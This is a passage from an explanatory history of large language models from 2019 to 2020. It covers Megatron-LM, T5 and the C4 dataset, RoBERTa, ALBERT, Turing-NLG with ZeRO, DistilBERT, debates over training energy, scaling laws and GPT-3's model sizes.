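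The comparison with earlier records is less straightforward. Megatron-LM's smallest model has the same number of layers and the same width as the 355-million-parameter GPT-2, but its perplexity on WikiText-103 was 19.3, compared with 26.4 for GPT-2. Size can't explain this difference, which probably comes from the training data. WikiText-103 consists of Wikipedia articles, which GPT-2's training text excluded, while Nvidia's researchers removed only the test articles from theirs.

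The LAMBADA comparison understates Megatron-LM's improvement over GPT-2, because GPT-2's score used a filter for common words and Megatron-LM's did not. Compared with GPT-2's unfiltered score of 52.7%, Megatron-LM's lead was about 14 points, rather than about three.

The training data strongly affected the performance of the 8.3-billion-parameter model. The technology publisher Packt reported that the first version, from August, had a WikiText perplexity of 17.41 and began to overfit after about six passes through its training text. Nvidia's *MegatronLM*, the project's web page, records a switch to a larger dataset on September 5 and gives a perplexity of 10.81 for a model of the same size.

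Megatron-LM produced fluent but unreliable text. When prompted with a passage about OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, it generated the false claim that DeepMind had released a larger model called GPT-3 in December 2016.

### Layer normalization in larger BERT models

Earlier attempts to enlarge BERT beyond 340 million parameters had produced worse models, which suggested that this kind of transformer had reached its limit. In a March 2020 revision of their paper, Shoeybi and colleagues traced the problem to the placement of layer normalization, a step that rescales each token's list of numbers to a standard average and spread.

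Every block in a transformer adds its output to its input, so that information can also pass around the block. If F is the block and N is normalization, BERT and the original transformer turn an input x into

N(x + F(x)),

while GPT-2 turns it into

x + F(N(x)).

BERT's arrangement normalizes the whole signal after every block, 48 times in a 24-layer model, and the gradients pass back through the same steps. GPT-2's arrangement normalizes only the copy that enters the block, and the original x continues unchanged to the addition. This gives gradients a direct route from the last layer to the first, which is the usual explanation for why such networks are easier to train.

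The apparent limit on BERT's size came from a flaw in its design. When Shoeybi and colleagues moved the normalization to the input of each block, training became stable and the training error fell. They could then train versions with 1.3 and 3.9 billion parameters, which did better than the smaller model on reading comprehension and other tasks.

### T5's text-to-text format

Dozens of groups had proposed new ways to pretrain and fine-tune models, but they used different data, model sizes and training times, so it was hard to tell which changes helped. At Google, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* by starting from one standard model and changing one thing at a time.

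The T5 researchers turned every task into text in and text out so that they could use the same model and training procedure for all of them. A few words at the start of the input identify the task. For translation, the input might be "translate English to German: That is good." and the correct output "Das ist gut." For MNLI, the input contains two sentences and the output is a word such as "entailment". For a task that asks for a similarity score from 1 to 5, the researchers rounded the scores to the nearest 0.2 and trained the model to write a number such as "2.6". A classification model could answer with something that isn't a label, such as "hamburger", which would count as wrong, but they never saw this happen.

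Pretraining has the same form. The procedure might remove "for inviting" and "last" from "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week" and leave a different marker in each gap. The encoder reads the result, and the decoder writes the missing words in order, each group after its marker. The procedure removes about 15% of the tokens, as in BERT. Writing only the missing words takes less computation than writing the whole sentence.

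### The C4 dataset

The comparison needed more text than earlier datasets held. Raffel and colleagues took text from Common Crawl, the web archive that OpenAI had avoided for GPT-2, and cleaned it with simple rules. They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and pages that language-detection software classified as English with a probability of at least 99%. They dropped pages that had fewer than five sentences or contained a word on a list of obscenities, placeholder text, or a curly bracket, which usually indicates computer code. If the same three consecutive sentences appeared more than once, they kept one copy.

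Common Crawl yields around 20 TB of text a month, and the filtering rules reduced the April 2019 crawl to about 750 GB. The resulting dataset, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), is nearly 20 times the size of GPT-2's. Its size mattered because repeating text many times during training could make a model worse. Some smaller, more specialized datasets gave better results on particular tasks, but the final training run would have repeated them hundreds of times.

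### Four ways to spend four times the computation

The standard model has 220 million parameters, with an encoder and a decoder each about the size of the smaller BERT. It trained on 34 billion tokens, about a quarter of BERT's total. Raffel and colleagues then asked how best to use four times as much computation. They could train the model for four times as many steps, use batches four times as large, enlarge the model, or average the predictions of four separately trained models.

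SuperGLUE is a harder successor to GLUE. The table's SQuAD column shows how often the model's answer to a question about a passage exactly matches a correct one. The summarization column measures how many two-word sequences the model's summaries share with human ones, and the last column gives BLEU scores.

| Use of the computation | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD | Summarization | English to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
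| Standard model | 83.28 | 71.36 | 80.88 | 19.24 | 26.98 |
| 4 times the steps | 85.33 | 74.72 | 82.45 | 19.33 | 27.08 |
| 4 times the batch size | 84.60 | 74.64 | 82.52 | 19.42 | 27.07 |
| 2 times the size, 2 times the steps | 86.18 | 77.18 | 84.18 | 19.66 | 27.52 |
| 4 times the size | 85.91 | 78.04 | 83.86 | 19.73 | 27.47 |
| Ensemble of 4 models | 84.77 | 71.74 | 83.09 | 20.10 | 28.05 |
| Ensemble, separate fine-tuning only | 84.05 | 71.55 | 82.36 | 19.57 | 27.55 |

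The researchers ran each of these once. They had trained the standard model ten times, and its scores had a standard deviation of 0.24 points on GLUE and 0.42 on SuperGLUE. Compared with that variation, the advantage of a larger model over longer training is modest on GLUE (0.6 points) but large on SuperGLUE (3.3 points). Doubling both model size and training steps worked about as well as quadrupling size alone.

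The ensemble did best at summarization and English-to-German translation, but its SuperGLUE score hardly improved. The ensemble in the last row was made by fine-tuning one pretrained model four times, so it used less than the full compute budget.

The options also differ in how much computation the trained model takes to use. A model four times as large takes about four times as much, and so does an ensemble of four models. Training a small model for longer doesn't increase the computation needed to use it.

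### How T5 reached 11 billion parameters

Raffel and colleagues made their final models larger and trained them for longer. All five sizes trained on about a trillion tokens, 31 times as many as the standard model. By the usual rule, with half the parameters active per token, training the largest took about 3.5 × 10²² operations, more than four times as many as Megatron-LM.

| Model | Parameters | Layers in each half | Width | d_ff | Heads × head size |
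|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 million | 6 | 512 | 2,048 | 8 × 64 |
| Base | 220 million | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 12 × 64 |
| Large | 770 million | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16 × 64 |
| 3B | 2.8 billion | 24 | 1,024 | 16,384 | 32 × 128 |
| 11B | 11 billion | 24 | 1,024 | 65,536 | 128 × 128 |

The three largest T5 models have the same number of layers and the same embedding size. The parameter count grew from 770 million to 11 billion only because the feed-forward hidden layers and the combined attention heads both became 16 times as wide. The largest model has 72 attention blocks, including the decoder's cross-attention blocks, and 48 feed-forward blocks.

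| Part of the largest T5 | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 72 × 4 × 1,024 × (128 × 128) | 4.83 billion |
| Feed-forward | 48 × 2 × 1,024 × 65,536 | 6.44 billion |
| Embedding table | 32,000 × 1,024 | 0.03 billion |
| Total | | 11.3 billion |

A model of the usual shape with the same number of layers would need a width of 4,096 to have as many weights. Raffel and colleagues say they enlarged d_ff because processors such as TPUs are most efficient at large matrix multiplications, like those in feed-forward blocks.

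T5's wide blocks also suited Mesh-TensorFlow, which Google used to split the model across processors. The same had been true of Google's earlier 4.9-billion-parameter model. At each block, the processors exchange as many numbers per token as the model's width, which is 1,024 for T5 and 3,072 for Megatron-LM.

A model shape that suits the hardware isn't necessarily the best one for language. Google's later revision of T5 gave the largest model a width of 4,096 and a much smaller d_ff, while keeping its total size almost the same.

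### T5's scores

| Model | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 77.4 | 63.3 |
| Base | 82.7 | 76.2 |
| Large | 86.4 | 82.3 |
| 3B | 88.5 | 86.4 |
| 11B | 90.3 | 88.9 |
| Best earlier result | 89.4 | 84.6 |

Each model is roughly four times the size of the one before it. The gain from each step up shrinks from 12.9 to 2.5 points on SuperGLUE and from 5.3 to 1.8 on GLUE, partly because the scores are approaching their maximum. The largest model came within a point of the human score of 89.8 on SuperGLUE and set records on 18 of the study's 24 tasks. Raffel and colleagues considered its size the most important reason for those records.

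The exception was translation, where T5 set no records. Going from 770 million to 11 billion parameters raised the English-to-German score only from 32.0 to 32.1 BLEU. The English-to-Romanian score stayed at 28.1, ten points below the best earlier system. The researchers suspected that the English-only pretraining text was partly to blame, and noted that most of the best systems used extra training examples made by machine translation.

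Other improvements to the method contributed. To measure them, Raffel and colleagues trained the original 220-million-parameter model on a trillion tokens and compared it with T5's Base version, which had the same size and amount of pretraining. The Base version scored 1.2 points higher on GLUE and 1.7 higher on SuperGLUE.

### RoBERTa and ALBERT

In July 2019, Liu, Ott and colleagues at Facebook and the University of Washington made the strongest case for longer training. Their paper, *RoBERTa*, concluded that BERT had been "significantly undertrained". They kept the larger BERT's layers and changed how it was trained. Their model has 355 million parameters, slightly more than the larger BERT, because its vocabulary is larger.

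They dropped BERT's passage-matching task, used much larger batches, and blanked out different words each time the model saw a text. The table shows the results as they then added data and training steps. The MNLI and SST-2 scores are accuracies. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions with no answer in the passage, and its score gives partial credit for partly correct answers.

| Model | Training text | Sequences processed | MNLI | SST-2 | SQuAD 2.0 |
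|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, larger version | 16 GB | 0.26 billion | 86.6 | 93.7 | 81.8 |
| RoBERTa | 16 GB | 0.8 billion | 89.0 | 95.3 | 87.3 |
| With more text | 160 GB | 0.8 billion | 89.3 | 95.6 | 87.7 |
| Trained for longer | 160 GB | 2.5 billion | 90.0 | 96.1 | 88.7 |
| Trained for longer still | 160 GB | 4.1 billion | 90.2 | 96.4 | 89.4 |

RoBERTa scored 3.6 points higher than BERT on MNLI at nearly the same size, while tripling BERT's size had added 2.2 points. Two thirds of RoBERTa's improvement came from a better training procedure and about three times as many training sequences, before Liu and colleagues added any text. Even the longest run showed no overfitting, and they expected further training to help.

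RoBERTa was a small model that took a lot of compute to train. Its longest run covered about 2.2 trillion tokens, 16 times as many as BERT's and twice as many as T5's. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that run took 4.7 × 10²¹ operations, 60% of the total for Megatron-LM, which had 23 times as many parameters.

*ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019), from Google and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, reduced the number of parameters. It used the same weights for every layer, so a 12-layer model stored only one layer's weights. It also shortened its embedding vectors to 128 numbers and used a small matrix to expand them to the model's width.

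With these savings, a model about as deep and wide as the larger BERT had 18 million parameters instead of 334 million. It trained 1.7 times as fast, but it averaged 82.4 over five tests, compared with the larger BERT's 85.2. To make up for this, Lan and colleagues made the layers much wider. Their largest main version had a width of 4,096 and 235 million parameters, about 30% fewer than the larger BERT, and averaged 88.7.

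This ALBERT model takes little storage but a lot of computation. Its single stored layer has 201 million weights, and every token passes through it 12 times, which takes as much arithmetic as a dense model with 2.4 billion layer weights. Lan and colleagues found that it processed text about three times more slowly than BERT. When they gave the two models about the same training time, ALBERT still scored higher, with 88.7 against BERT's 87.2. An ensemble of ALBERT models held the GLUE record of 89.4 that T5 broke a month later.

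### What T5's experiments imply about size

T5's fourfold test suggests that both longer training and larger models would have helped researchers, although RoBERTa can look like evidence for longer training instead of larger models. Longer training improved the standard model on every task in the comparison, as RoBERTa's results would predict. But a larger model trained with the same amount of computation generally did better, even though the standard model had trained on much less text than BERT and so had plenty of room to benefit from more.

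The trillion-token run is stronger evidence for this. It used about 31 times the standard model's pretraining computation and reached 84.8 on GLUE and 73.9 on SuperGLUE. The model that was four times as large reached 85.9 and 78.0 with four times the computation. At 220 million parameters, then, a very long training run used most of its computation inefficiently. The long run also scored slightly below the model trained for four times the standard number of steps, possibly because that model was also fine-tuned for longer.

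T5's fourfold test cannot settle the ALBERT paper's claim that a model needs fewer stored parameters, because enlarging the model increased both its parameters and its computation. Raffel and colleagues came closer in another experiment, which compared the standard model with one whose encoder and decoder shared weights and with one that had half as many layers.

| Design | Parameters | Computation | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
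|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers in each half | Full | Full | 83.28 | 71.36 |
| 12 layers in each half, shared weights | Half | Full | 82.81 | 70.73 |
| 6 layers in each half | Half | Half | 80.88 | 68.42 |

Halving the parameters while keeping computation the same lowered scores by about half a point on each benchmark. Halving the computation as well lowered them by about another two points. At this size, larger models seem to benefit mostly from the additional processing of each token, which is consistent with ALBERT's results. Parameter counts are therefore a rough guide to performance when models reuse their weights, though in ordinary dense models parameters and computation increase together.

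These results don't show that 11 billion parameters was the best use of T5's computation. The largest T5 beat the 3B version after training on the same number of tokens, so it used about four times as much computation. Raffel and colleagues did not train the 3B version for four times as long to compare. RoBERTa also scored 84.6 on SuperGLUE, higher than the 82.3 of T5's Large version, which had twice as many parameters but processed less than half as much text during training.

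The organizers of SQuAD keep the test questions secret by running submitted models on their own server. That server could not run the largest T5 models, so Raffel and colleagues reported results on the public validation questions instead.

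## Turing-NLG, February 2020

On February 10, 2020, Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, a decoder language model with 17 billion parameters. It was about 1.5 times the size of T5 and twice the size of Megatron-LM. Microsoft used Nvidia's method for splitting layers and added its own memory-saving method, ZeRO. Microsoft also copied most of Megatron-LM's training setup, so comparing the two models gives an unusually direct measure of the effect of doubling model size. By this time, some researchers were objecting to the growth in model size because of its cost and energy use.

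### The model and its training run

Turing-NLG has 78 layers, a width of 4,256 and 28 attention heads. Microsoft does not give the model's vocabulary size, so the table assumes Megatron-LM's 51,200 entries.

| Part of Turing-NLG | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 78 × 4 × 4,256² | 5.65 billion |
| Feed-forward | 78 × 8 × 4,256² | 11.30 billion |
| Embedding table | 51,200 × 4,256 | 0.22 billion |
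| Total | | 17.2 billion |

Training took 300,000 steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of 157 billion tokens. By the usual rule, that is 1.6 × 10²² operations, twice as many as for Megatron-LM. Turing-NLG was the largest dense model of early 2020, but T5 had taken more than twice as much computation to train.

Microsoft trained Turing-NLG on 16 Nvidia servers with 16 V100 processors each, according to NVIDIA's *Microsoft Trains Turing-NLG, World's Largest Transformer Language Model*. Rajbhandari and colleagues report a speed of 41.4 trillion operations a second per processor, about a third of the V100's theoretical maximum. At that speed, training would have taken about 18 days, or 24 if the reported speed includes the operations used to recompute activations.

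### What doubling the size achieved

To make the results comparable with Megatron-LM's, Microsoft used the same batch size, sequence length, number of steps and type of training data. *Bigger is Better*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the scores.

| Model | Parameters | WikiText-103 perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 8.3 billion | 10.81 | 66.5% |
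| Turing-NLG | 17.2 billion | 10.21 | 68.0% |

Perplexity fell by 5.6% and accuracy rose by 1.5 points. These gains were smaller than those between Nvidia's two largest models, where each doubling in size lowered perplexity by about 9% and raised accuracy by about 3 points.

The comparison probably understates the benefit of size, because Turing-NLG's training stopped before its learning rate had fallen as far as Megatron-LM's. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. Researchers usually lower it gradually, and a model's predictions improve as it falls. Shoeybi and colleagues lowered Megatron-LM's rate over the whole run, to 7% of its peak. Microsoft planned to lower Turing-NLG's over 500,000 steps but stopped training at 300,000, when the rate was more than a third of its peak. Turing-NLG still passed Megatron-LM's best validation score before its own run ended.

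Each result also comes from a single run, and the two models may not have been trained on exactly the same text. More importantly, Microsoft held the amount of text constant, but Turing-NLG used twice as much computation as Megatron-LM. Nobody trained the smaller model for twice as long to see whether it would catch up.

### How ZeRO divides memory

In ordinary data parallelism, every processor stores the same 16 bytes for each parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for the gradient and 12 for the optimizer's values. A system of 64 processors therefore stores 64 copies, most of which are unused most of the time. A processor needs the optimizer's values only when it updates the weights, and a layer's weights only while it is working on that layer.

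ZeRO, short for Zero Redundancy Optimizer, makes each processor responsible for a share of the parameters. It has three stages, each building on the one before:

1. Each processor stores the optimizer's values only for its own share. It updates those weights and sends the new ones to the other processors.
2. Each processor also keeps the summed gradients only for its own share.
3. Each processor also stores the weights only for its own share. The others receive a layer's weights when they need them and delete them after use.

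Rajbhandari and colleagues work through an example with 7.5 billion parameters and 64 processors.

| Method | Bytes per parameter on each processor | Memory per processor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 16 | 120 GB |
| Stage one | 4 + 12/64 | 31.4 GB |
| Stage two | 2 + 14/64 | 16.6 GB |
| Stage three | 16/64 | 1.9 GB |

ZeRO's first two stages need no extra communication. An ordinary all-reduce works in two halves. In the first, each processor receives and adds up all the processors' gradients for one share of the parameters. In the second, the processors send each other these totals. ZeRO keeps the first half, has each processor update its share of the parameters, and then sends out the new weights instead of the totals, which takes the same amount of data. Stage three sends the weights twice, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass, so it moves 50% more data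 than an ordinary all-reduce.

ZeRO divides what the processors store, while tensor parallelism also divides the calculation inside each layer. Tensor parallelism works poorly between servers because the links are slower than those within a server. When Rajbhandari and colleagues used Megatron-LM's method to spread a 40-billion-parameter model over two servers, the model ran at less than 5% of the hardware's maximum speed. Unlike memory-saving optimizers such as Adafactor, ZeRO leaves the training procedure unchanged.

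In a test on 64 processors, stage one alone raised the size of the largest model that could train without model parallelism from 1.3 billion parameters to 6.2 billion. A group with enough processors could now train a model four times the size of GPT-2 without splitting its layers.

### What ZeRO changed for Turing-NLG

Microsoft released ZeRO as part of DeepSpeed, a free software library, on the day it announced Turing-NLG. According to Microsoft's *ZeRO & DeepSpeed*, Turing-NLG used only stage one of ZeRO. Rajbhandari and colleagues later wrote that the model was trained with a version that included stage two. The earlier account is more likely to be right, because it describes stages two and three as future work, and Microsoft did not release stage two until May.

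Microsoft combined stage one with Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism. The memory formulas show why this allowed it to split each layer among 4 processors instead of 16:

- With a 16-way split and no ZeRO, each processor holds 1.07 billion parameters, which take 17 GB.
- With an 8-way split and no ZeRO, they take 34 GB, slightly more than a V100 has.
- With a 4-way split and no ZeRO, they take 69 GB.
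- With a 4-way split and the optimizer's values divided among 64 groups, they take 18 GB.

With stage one, a 4-way split therefore used almost the same amount of memory as a 16-way split. If each group of processors handles eight sequences at a time, a batch of 512 needs 64 groups, which takes 1,024 processors in groups of 16 but only 256 in groups of four. Each processor also does more work between exchanges, and Microsoft reported a threefold speedup.

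The comparison with 1,024 processors is partly hypothetical. Megatron-LM's software could not have run this exact model, because its 28 attention heads do not divide evenly among 16 processors. But the older method could probably have trained a model of about this size with a different number of heads. Shoeybi and colleagues put the limit for one 16-processor server at about 16 billion parameters, and Rajbhandari and colleagues put it at 16 to 20 billion. ZeRO contributed to this record mainly by greatly reducing the computing resources needed.

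### Microsoft's reasons for a larger model

Microsoft wanted one model that many products could share. It had observed that larger models with more varied pretraining data did better on many tasks, even with fewer training examples. It therefore considered training "a large centralized multi-task model" more efficient than training a new model for every task. The team behind Turing-NLG was already supplying technology to Bing, Office and Xbox.

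The second reason was the cost of labeled data. One intended use was to answer search queries with a full sentence instead of a highlighted phrase, and Microsoft had at most 100,000 examples of questions, passages and suitable answers for this. After training on a few thousand of them, Turing-NLG did better than the company's previous system, which had gone through the same data several times.

This result is weak evidence that size helped, because the previous system was an LSTM. A pretrained transformer with a tenth of the parameters might also have beaten it, but Microsoft did not report testing one. For summarization, the company fine-tuned Turing-NLG on about four million examples from nearly all the public datasets, so those results provide little evidence about learning from few examples. Microsoft hoped the model would later summarize emails and Word documents, for which hardly any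 labeled examples existed.

### The record as publicity

Microsoft gave away DeepSpeed but did not release Turing-NLG, so for most people the model was mainly an advertisement for the software. It was also good publicity for Nvidia, because it ran on the company's servers and used its software. Nvidia promoted the new record even though Turing-NLG was twice the size of Nvidia's own model. Microsoft's *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* describes a successor with 530 billion parameters that the two companies later trained together.

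Press coverage repeated the size claim and sometimes got the ranking wrong. VentureBeat called Megatron-LM "now the second biggest Transformer model", and ITPro's *Microsoft unveils 'largest ever' AI natural language model* named Megatron-LM and Grover as the largest models until then. Both omitted T5, which Google had reported four months earlier. Microsoft's own DeepSpeed post listed T5 at 11 billion parameters. BigDATAwire (2020) added the word "language" to Microsoft's claim, but the claim was still inaccurate because the larger sparse model from 2017 was also a language model.

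The chart of model sizes that opened Microsoft's announcement may have contributed to the confusion. Microsoft adapted it from *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, which Sanh, Debut and colleagues at the AI software company Hugging Face had published in October 2019, the same month as T5. Their paper was about making models smaller, and they had drawn the chart to illustrate a trend that worried them.

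### DistilBERT and the case for small models

Sanh and colleagues worried about the environmental impact of training larger models, and about computing and memory requirements that could keep people from using them, especially on phones. They used distillation instead, training a small model to imitate a large one. Given "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful" and a blank, BERT assigns high probabilities to "day" and "life" and lower ones to "future", "story" and "world". The small model learns to match all these probabilities, which contain more information than the one correct word.

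DistilBERT has half as many layers as the smaller BERT and 66 million parameters instead of 110 million. It scored 77.0 on GLUE, 97% of BERT's 79.5, and ran about 60% faster. Training took 90 hours on eight V100s, while RoBERTa took a day on 1,024. DistilBERT's losses were larger on some GLUE tasks, such as RTE, where accuracy dropped from 69.3% to 59.9%.

Distillation still requires a large model, because the small one is trained to imitate it. When Sanh and colleagues left out the training objective that makes the model match BERT's probabilities, DistilBERT's GLUE score fell by 3.0 points. When they started from random weights instead of copying every second layer from BERT, it fell by 3.7. Shoeybi and colleagues proposed distilling small models from their large ones. The strongest argument for DistilBERT is that if a small model is good enough for a task, running a large one wastes computation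 every time. Hugging Face's *Large Language Models* similarly recommends using the smallest model that is accurate enough.

### Energy, cost and access

The environmental objection drew on *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), in which Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum measured the power that processors used while training several models and multiplied it by the published training times. They added 58% for cooling and other data-center overhead, then converted the total to emissions using average US emissions per unit of electricity.

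| Training run | Energy | Emissions (CO₂ equivalent) | Cost of renting processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer, big | 201 kWh | 87 kg | $289–$981 |
| BERT, smaller version | 1,507 kWh | 652 kg | $3,751–$12,571 |
| GPT-2 | Not estimated | Not estimated | $12,902–$43,008 |
| Architecture search | 656,347 kWh | 284,000 kg | $0.9–$3.2 million |

The GPT-2 row is based on a Reddit comment in which the model's developers said they had trained it for a week on 32 TPUv3 chips. Strubell and colleagues could not estimate the training's energy use because Google had not published the chips' power consumption.

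The last row attracted the most attention because its figure equals the lifetime emissions of about five cars. It covers an automated search in which Google tried many variations on the transformer's design, rather than the training of one model. But ordinary development also takes many training runs. Strubell and colleagues counted 4,789 over six months in the records of one of their own projects. Renting the processors for all of them would have cost $103,000 to $350,000, compared with $52 to $175 for a single run.

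In *Green AI*, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) criticized researchers for rewarding accuracy over efficiency. In a sample of 60 papers from three leading conferences, between 75% and 90% of each conference's papers aimed mainly at accuracy, and far fewer aimed at efficiency. They proposed that papers report the total number of operations behind a result, including all trial runs. They considered parameter counts a poor substitute because models of the same size can do very different amounts of work. T5 and Megatron-LM are examples of this.

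Schwartz and colleagues did not want researchers to stop building large models. They accepted that larger models still performed better, though with diminishing returns, and their own institute had helped train Grover. A 2025 review, also titled *Green AI*, finds that their definition of efficient research is still the one most researchers cite.

### Corrections and the developers' reply

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put the architecture search's actual emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower than the earlier estimate of 284 tonnes. Most of the error arose because Strubell and colleagues had assumed that Google's researchers searched with full-size models, when they had used small test models. The rest arose because Google's processors and data centers were more efficient than they had assumed. Most of the researchers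 behind the correction worked at Google, and one had led the search, but they also had measurements that outsiders lacked.

The correction does not apply to ordinary training. For the big version of the original transformer on the same type of processor, Patterson and colleagues calculated 316 kWh, over 50% more than the 2019 estimate. As models grew, single training runs came to use more energy than the search. Training T5 used 86 MWh, 11 times as much as the search had actually used, and emitted 47 tonnes. Training GPT-3 used 1,287 MWh and emitted 552 tonnes, nearly twice the mistaken emissions figure for the search and about three times the emissions of a passenger jet flying from San Francisco to New York and back.

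Patterson and colleagues did not estimate the energy used to train Turing-NLG. If each of its V100 processors drew as much power as GPT-3's V100s did, its final training run used roughly 40 to 55 MWh, less than T5's.

The developers' main reply was that one large model can replace many small ones. Patterson and colleagues pointed out that a model like GPT-3 can take on new tasks without retraining, which saves energy, and Microsoft had made a similar argument for Turing-NLG. But training often takes less energy than running the finished model. Nvidia estimated that running finished models makes up 80 to 90% of machine-learning work in data centers, and a larger dense model uses more energy each time it runs. A shared model therefore saves energy only if it replaces enough separate training runs to offset the extra energy needed to run it. Patterson and colleagues saw more promise in sparse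 models, which could match dense ones with less than a tenth of the energy.

Strubell and colleagues considered unequal access to computing just as serious as emissions, and lowering emissions would not reduce it. They feared that researchers without large budgets would have to give up good ideas, and called for publicly funded computing centers that universities could share. At the rental prices they used, Turing-NLG's final training run would have cost roughly $80,000 to $360,000. Patterson and colleagues agreed that such costs shut many researchers out, and supported the call to report efficiency alongside accuracy.

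## Scaling laws and GPT-3, January to May 2020

Before 2020, teams had little basis for predicting how good a record-size model would be. In January 2020, OpenAI published formulas that predict a language model's error from its size, training data and training compute. In May, it reported GPT-3, a dense transformer with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as Turing-NLG. The formulas gave OpenAI grounds to expect that a much larger model would predict text better, but OpenAI could not use them to predict which tasks the model would be able to do.

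### Baidu's learning curves

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu measured how error falls as training data grows. For each task, they cut a dataset into random samples, each about twice as large as the one before, and searched for the model size that did best on each sample. The experiments used about 50 years of processor time.

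In every task, error followed a power law once there was enough data:

error ≈ a × m^β,

where m is the amount of training data, and a and β are constants for the task. The exponent β is negative, and the further it is from zero, the faster error falls.

| Task | Exponent β | Drop in error when data doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | −0.066 | 4.4% |
| Translation | −0.128 | 8.5% |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 19% |
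| Image classification | −0.309 | 19% |

Theory had predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, which would cut error by 29% or 50% with each doubling. Language models improved just as regularly but far more slowly.

Better designs did not change the exponent. A four-layer LSTM did about 1.5% worse than a two-layer one, and a quite different recurrent network did about as well, but as the data grew, all three improved at nearly the same rate. Hestness and colleagues concluded that adding data and computation was a less risky way to make progress than inventing new designs, which often depended on "unreliable epiphany". A company could also extend the curve to estimate how much computation a given accuracy would require.

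The best model size grew more slowly than the amount of data. For word prediction, the best model for ten times the data had about five times the parameters. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) described the Baidu results as "strikingly consistent" and modeled the effects of data and model size together.

### OpenAI's formulas

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. They used between 22 million and 23 billion tokens from an enlarged version of GPT-2's WebText. They measured loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity.

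For models with enough data, trained until they had almost stopped improving, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076.

Increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, a cut of about 16%. Going from GPT-2's size to ten times that size, the formula's predicted loss falls from 2.31 to 1.94, and perplexity from 10.0 to 6.9. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by only 5%, so a developer who wanted a large improvement from size alone had to make the model many times larger.

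A model's shape had little effect on its loss. A transformer with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's design, which has 48 layers of width 1,600. Engineers could therefore choose a shape that suited their hardware.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training. The best model size grew as

N ∝ C^0.73,

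where C is training compute. Ten times the compute thus calls for 10^0.73, or about 5.4, times the parameters. That leaves only 1.9 times as many tokens, and most of those should go into larger batches instead of more training steps.

The rule favors large models because they learned more from each token. Researchers usually trained a model until its loss was close to the lowest it could reach. According to the formulas, they could reach the same loss with 65% less compute by training a model 2.7 times as large and stopping when its loss was still about 10% above its own minimum.

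Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that "big models may be more important than big data", and they noted that Baidu's results pointed the other way. Under Baidu's exponent for words, a model ten times as large goes with 28 times as much data, whereas under OpenAI's it needs only 5.5 times as much to avoid overfitting. The two groups measured slightly different things. Baidu looked for the best model for a given dataset, using recurrent networks without the usual protections against overfitting, while OpenAI asked how much data a given transformer needed. The relationship mattered a great deal for dividing a training budget between model size and data, and the Chinchilla study of 2022 revised OpenAI's rule in favor of more data.

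OpenAI's researchers had no theory to explain the formulas, and they knew that the formulas had to fail somewhere. At a large enough scale, the rule for compute predicted a lower loss than the rule for data allowed. The two lines crossed at around a trillion parameters and 8.6 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten. Kaplan and colleagues described this point as many orders of magnitude away. Four months later, GPT-3 had about a sixth of that many parameters and used about a third of that compute.

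"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" left open whether a lower loss would make models better at useful tasks. It warned that smooth improvement in loss could hide sudden changes in ability.

### Why in-context learning should improve with size

GPT-3 tested that question. The scaling paper had ten authors, all of whom also worked on GPT-3, so the team knew its formulas well.

Like GPT-2's developers, Brown and colleagues wanted a model that could take on new tasks without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning requires labeled data for every task, and a fine-tuned model can pick up accidental patterns in a narrow dataset, so its score can overstate its ability. People often need only an instruction or a couple of examples to do a new task.

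The alternative, which OpenAI had tried with GPT-2, was to put the task into the text that the model continues. The GPT-3 paper calls this in-context learning. For example, a user might write several English sentences with their French translations, then one more English sentence for the model to translate. The model's weights do not change. Brown and colleagues tested three versions: zero-shot, with only an instruction; one-shot, with one example; and few-shot, with as many examples as fit, usually 10 to 100.

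GPT-2 had done poorly at in-context learning, so the case for trying again was that a larger model might do better. Brown and colleagues noted that the largest language models had grown from 100 million parameters to 300 million, 1.5 billion, 8 billion, 11 billion and finally 17 billion, with improvements at each step. Loss also fell smoothly with size. Because in-context learning requires a model to store many skills in its parameters, they thought it plausible that this ability would improve just as strongly. They trained eight models to test this hypothesis.

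### The design of GPT-3

The eight models share GPT-2's basic design and vocabulary, with a context of 2,048 tokens, twice GPT-2's. Each trained on 300 billion tokens.

| Parameters | Layers | Width | Tokens per batch | Training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 12 | 768 | 0.5 million | 2,400 |
| 350 million | 24 | 1,024 | 0.5 million | 860 |
| 760 million | 24 | 1,536 | 0.5 million | 395 |
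| 1.3 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 1 million | 231 |
| 2.7 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 1 million | 111 |
| 6.7 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 2 million | 45 |
| 13 billion | 40 | 5,140 | 2 million | 23 |
| 175 billion | 96 | 12,288 | 3.2 million | 1.7 |

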